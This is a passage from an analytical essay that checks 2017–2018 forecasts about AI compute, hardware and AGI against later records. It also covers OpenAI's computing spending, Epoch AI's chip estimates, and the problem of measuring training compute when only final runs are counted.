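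### Scoring the forecasts

Ilya Sutskever's July 2017 email, which OpenAI published, contains several forecasts with dates. The table adds those that Greg Brockman and Ryan Carey made in 2018. The last column shows where each forecast appears.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning hardware becomes ten times faster each year | 2021–2022 | Wrong. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs became about eight times faster in nearly five years | OpenAI |
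| Robotics is "completely solved" | July 2020 | Wrong | OpenAI |
| AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Missed the date | OpenAI |
| AI consistently wins programming competitions | July 2020 | Missed the date | OpenAI |
| Convincing chatbots, but none that passes the Turing test | July 2020 | Roughly right | OpenAI |
| The 3.5-month doubling continues for five years, to about 2 × 10^28 FLOP | Mid-2023 | Wrong. Grok 4 used a fortieth of that two years later | Brockman, quoted by Carey |
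| A company reaches a $20 billion limit if it follows the trend | 2022 | Untested, because the trend ended first | Carey |
| The US government reaches a $200 billion limit if it follows the trend | 2023–2024 | Untested, for the same reason | Carey |
| Runs reach the median childhood estimate, about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, if the trend holds | End of 2021 | Roughly reached in 2025 | Carey |
| Runs reach 300 years at the same brain speed, about 9 × 10^27 FLOP, if the trend holds | Early 2023 | Grok 4 is still 18 times short | Carey |

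The chatbot forecast deserves some credit. In January 2020, Google described Meena, a chatbot intended to talk about anything. Lyzhov estimated that its training took 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about as much as AlphaGo Zero's. GPT-3 followed within the three years Sutskever had predicted. "Convincing" is vague, though, and a strict judge could say a convincing chatbot took longer.

Sutskever also made forecasts for the next few weeks and months. In June 2017, he expected OpenAI's program to win at one-against-one Dota 2 within a month, and it took two months to beat the best players. In July, he wrote that by the end of August OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Nobody has completely solved them. The Dota forecast was more accurate than those for robotics and adversarial examples. The Dota program was already close to the best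 players and improving with each day of training, while the other two problems had no similar record of progress.

His three-year milestones also assumed much faster hardware than he got. If OpenAI had bought the 5,000 GPUs he asked for, at an assumed 10^13 FLOP/s each, and the same number of chips had been 1,000 times faster by 2020, their combined peak speed would have been 5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. OpenAI passed that by the end of 2023, when it had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s. Chatbots were convincing by then, but none of the first three milestones had clearly happened. Models have since become much stronger at mathematics and programming, so those two forecasts look early rather than misguided. More computation in 2020 might have brought some of this progress forward, but there is no sign in the record that it would have been enough for robotics.

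Brockman claimed in writing only that "substantial increases" were possible each year, which has proved more accurate than his spoken forecast in the table. Developers made little use of that opportunity at first but used it heavily later. The 3.5-month doubling may already have ended by the time he spoke.

Carey's spending limits are harder to judge because they were upper bounds. He was right that the trend could not last more than ten years. But it ended long before any company had spent $20 billion on one experiment, so his spending limits were not what stopped it. He had, however, warned that spending might level off early.

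The childhood milestone arrived about three and a half years late. The exact date depends on whether a multiplication error in Carey's figure for the brain is corrected. With the correction, the requirement is about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a level that steady growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 would reach in early 2024. Neither date shows whether this much computation is enough for general AI, because Carey assumed a learning algorithm as efficient as a child's, whereas language models learn from far more text than any child could read.

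Carey had also suggested comparing AGI with a second step as large as the one from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. An equally large increase in computation would reach about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, and the trend would have reached that level after six years, in 2024. If computation grows fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, developers would reach it around the middle of 2028.

### From $30 million to $50 billion a year

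On 5 May 2026, Brockman testified in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, up from about $30 million in 2017, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026). Spending would thus have grown about 1,700-fold in nine years, or about 2.3-fold a year.

The $50 billion figure helped OpenAI in court. According to Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk 'was going to hit me,' OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026), it showed why a charity could never have covered the cost. It is unclear exactly what the figure includes. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI-Infrastruktur* notes that it may cover cloud use, reserved capacity, the cost of serving users and commitments to partners, so it should not be read as the price of hardware that OpenAI bought.

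Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the electrical capacity of the chips OpenAI uses, most of which it rents, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. A gigawatt supplies roughly 750,000 American homes. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in those two years, nearly twice as much as its electrical capacity, because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

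Epoch AI also estimates how much computation other leading developers were using in December 2025, expressing each total as a number of H100 GPUs.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
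| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

In 2017, Sutskever guessed that Google Brain owned 100,000 GPUs, while OpenAI had 600. In 2025, OpenAI was probably level with Google DeepMind, which had absorbed Google Brain, or slightly ahead. The intervals for the two overlap too much to rank them with confidence. The estimate for Google is especially uncertain because outsiders do not know how the company divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

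These totals cover many sites. The largest single data centres are approaching one gigawatt, and Epoch AI finds that a data centre that size takes about two years to build. Epoch also expects Meta's Hyperion to have more than twice Colossus 2's computing power by January 2028.

OpenAI's plans give a rough idea of what such a site costs. Goldman (2025), in *Meet the power broker of the AI age*, reports that the company had committed about $1.4 trillion to 30 gigawatts of capacity, or roughly $47 billion per gigawatt. This figure averages agreements with different terms, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of one site. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly earning about $13 billion a year.

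In February 2026, a source told Reuters that OpenAI was aiming to spend about $600 billion on computing through 2030 (*OpenAI projects US$50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*, The Standard). By July, a presentation to investors gave $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Although OpenAI has far better information than it had in 2017, it revised its five-year budget by more than 40% in five months, so the budget is poor evidence of what general AI will cost.

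### What the final run leaves out

Almost every estimate of training compute since 2018 has counted only the final training run for each model. This was a reasonable measure of effort when laboratories used most of their chips for research, but it captures much less of what developers do now.

At a third of peak speed, the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could perform about 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. A run of Grok 4's size would take 3% of that, or about ten days. The rest goes to other work:

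- **Experiments.** Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research computing on experiments, and only a minority on final runs. It finds the same pattern at other laboratories.
- **Reinforcement learning.** After a model has learned to predict text, developers have it attempt problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, score the answers, and adjust the weights to make good answers more likely.
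- **Running models.** Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly in 2025 between research and serving its roughly one billion users. In 2024, research had received a larger share.

Reinforcement learning makes the computation in even the final training run harder to count. The usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token is for training on existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model must first write the text, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Suppose it writes eight equally long answers to a problem and learns from only one. For each token of the chosen answer, writing all eight takes 8 × 2 = 16 FLOP per parameter and learning takes another 6, for a total of 22. Counting only the tokens used for learning would miss nearly three-quarters of the computation.

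Longer reasoning before an answer adds nothing to training compute. If developers move more of their chips to experiments, reinforcement learning or long reasoning, the largest final training runs could stop growing while total computing keeps rising. A plateau in the compute used for those runs in 2027 would therefore be weaker evidence of a slowdown than the one Lyzhov found in 2021.

### Was $10 billion enough?

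Sutskever wrote that AGI could "ultimately" be built with less than $10 billion in hardware. Brockman told Goldman that in 2017 the founders had begun to think they might need "$10 billion worth of hardware". Neither statement makes clear whether the money had to cover one run, one data centre or the whole search for an algorithm. The table compares the figure with each of these.

| What the money pays for | Approximate cost | Compared with $10 billion |
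|---|---|---|
| A run of Grok 4's size on modern hardware | $0.3–0.5 billion | 3–5% |
| A one-gigawatt data centre | $47 billion | 5 times |
| OpenAI's computing in 2025 | $17 billion | 1.7 times |
| OpenAI's computing in 2026 | $50 billion | 5 times |

The first row assumes that Colossus 2 cost about as much as an average gigawatt in OpenAI's plans and will last three to five years, so a 12-day run uses up a small part of its life. The 2025 figure follows from Epoch AI's statement that the 2026 budget is roughly three times larger.

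If $10 billion has to cover only the hardware that trains the final system, it would buy about 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity, roughly what OpenAI was using at the end of 2023. A site of that size, with chips like those OpenAI had in 2025, could repeat Grok 4's training in about three months. Someone who believes such models are already general could say Sutskever was right.

But Sutskever's email describes years of experiments on this hardware to find the algorithm, so the budget should cover research as well. Counting half of OpenAI's 2025 computing bill as research gives about $8 billion. If computing in 2024 cost about a third as much, and more than half of that went to research, the total for the two years is around $11 billion. OpenAI's spending on research computing had therefore probably passed $10 billion by the end of 2025. This comparison is a little unfair to Sutskever, since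 OpenAI's rent includes electricity and the cloud companies' profits, and his figure was for hardware alone, but a second year of spending at the 2026 rate makes that difference unimportant. Unless a system from 2025 or earlier counts as AGI, his estimate was too low.

The claim that AGI would require "billions of dollars per year", which OpenAI dates to early 2017, has matched the record more closely. OpenAI's research computing alone now costs that much. The record cannot show whether so much spending was necessary, because several companies were racing one another and each had reason to spend more than it would have without competitors.

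### What nobody can score

Leading developers no longer publish how much computation they use for training. In 2018, Amodei and Hernandez could confirm most of their estimates with the researchers who had trained the systems. Epoch AI now has to estimate the chips a company uses from disclosures about power, financial filings and analysts' reports. It can count a model only when there is enough information to estimate its training compute. Epoch AI says that for thresholds well below the largest runs, such as 10^23 FLOP, the true number of published models could easily be four times its projections.

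Grok 4's training run is therefore only the largest that outsiders have been able to estimate. If the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since July 2025, someone should have completed one of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026. Nobody outside the companies can say whether this has happened. Developers could instead have decided that reinforcement learning was a better use of the same chips.

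The forecasts of AGI are even harder to settle. Sutskever's schedule implied a date between 2023 and 2025, and whether he was right depends on what counts as general. OpenAI's charter defines AGI much as Brockman did to Congress, as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Researchers could test this by comparing AI with workers in each occupation, though they would have to decide how to count jobs that AI does only partly. Goldman reports that at a company event in 2025, Brockman instead described AGI as a "continuous process" and an important milestone, but not the end. If AGI is a continuous process, it has no arrival date to compare with a forecast.
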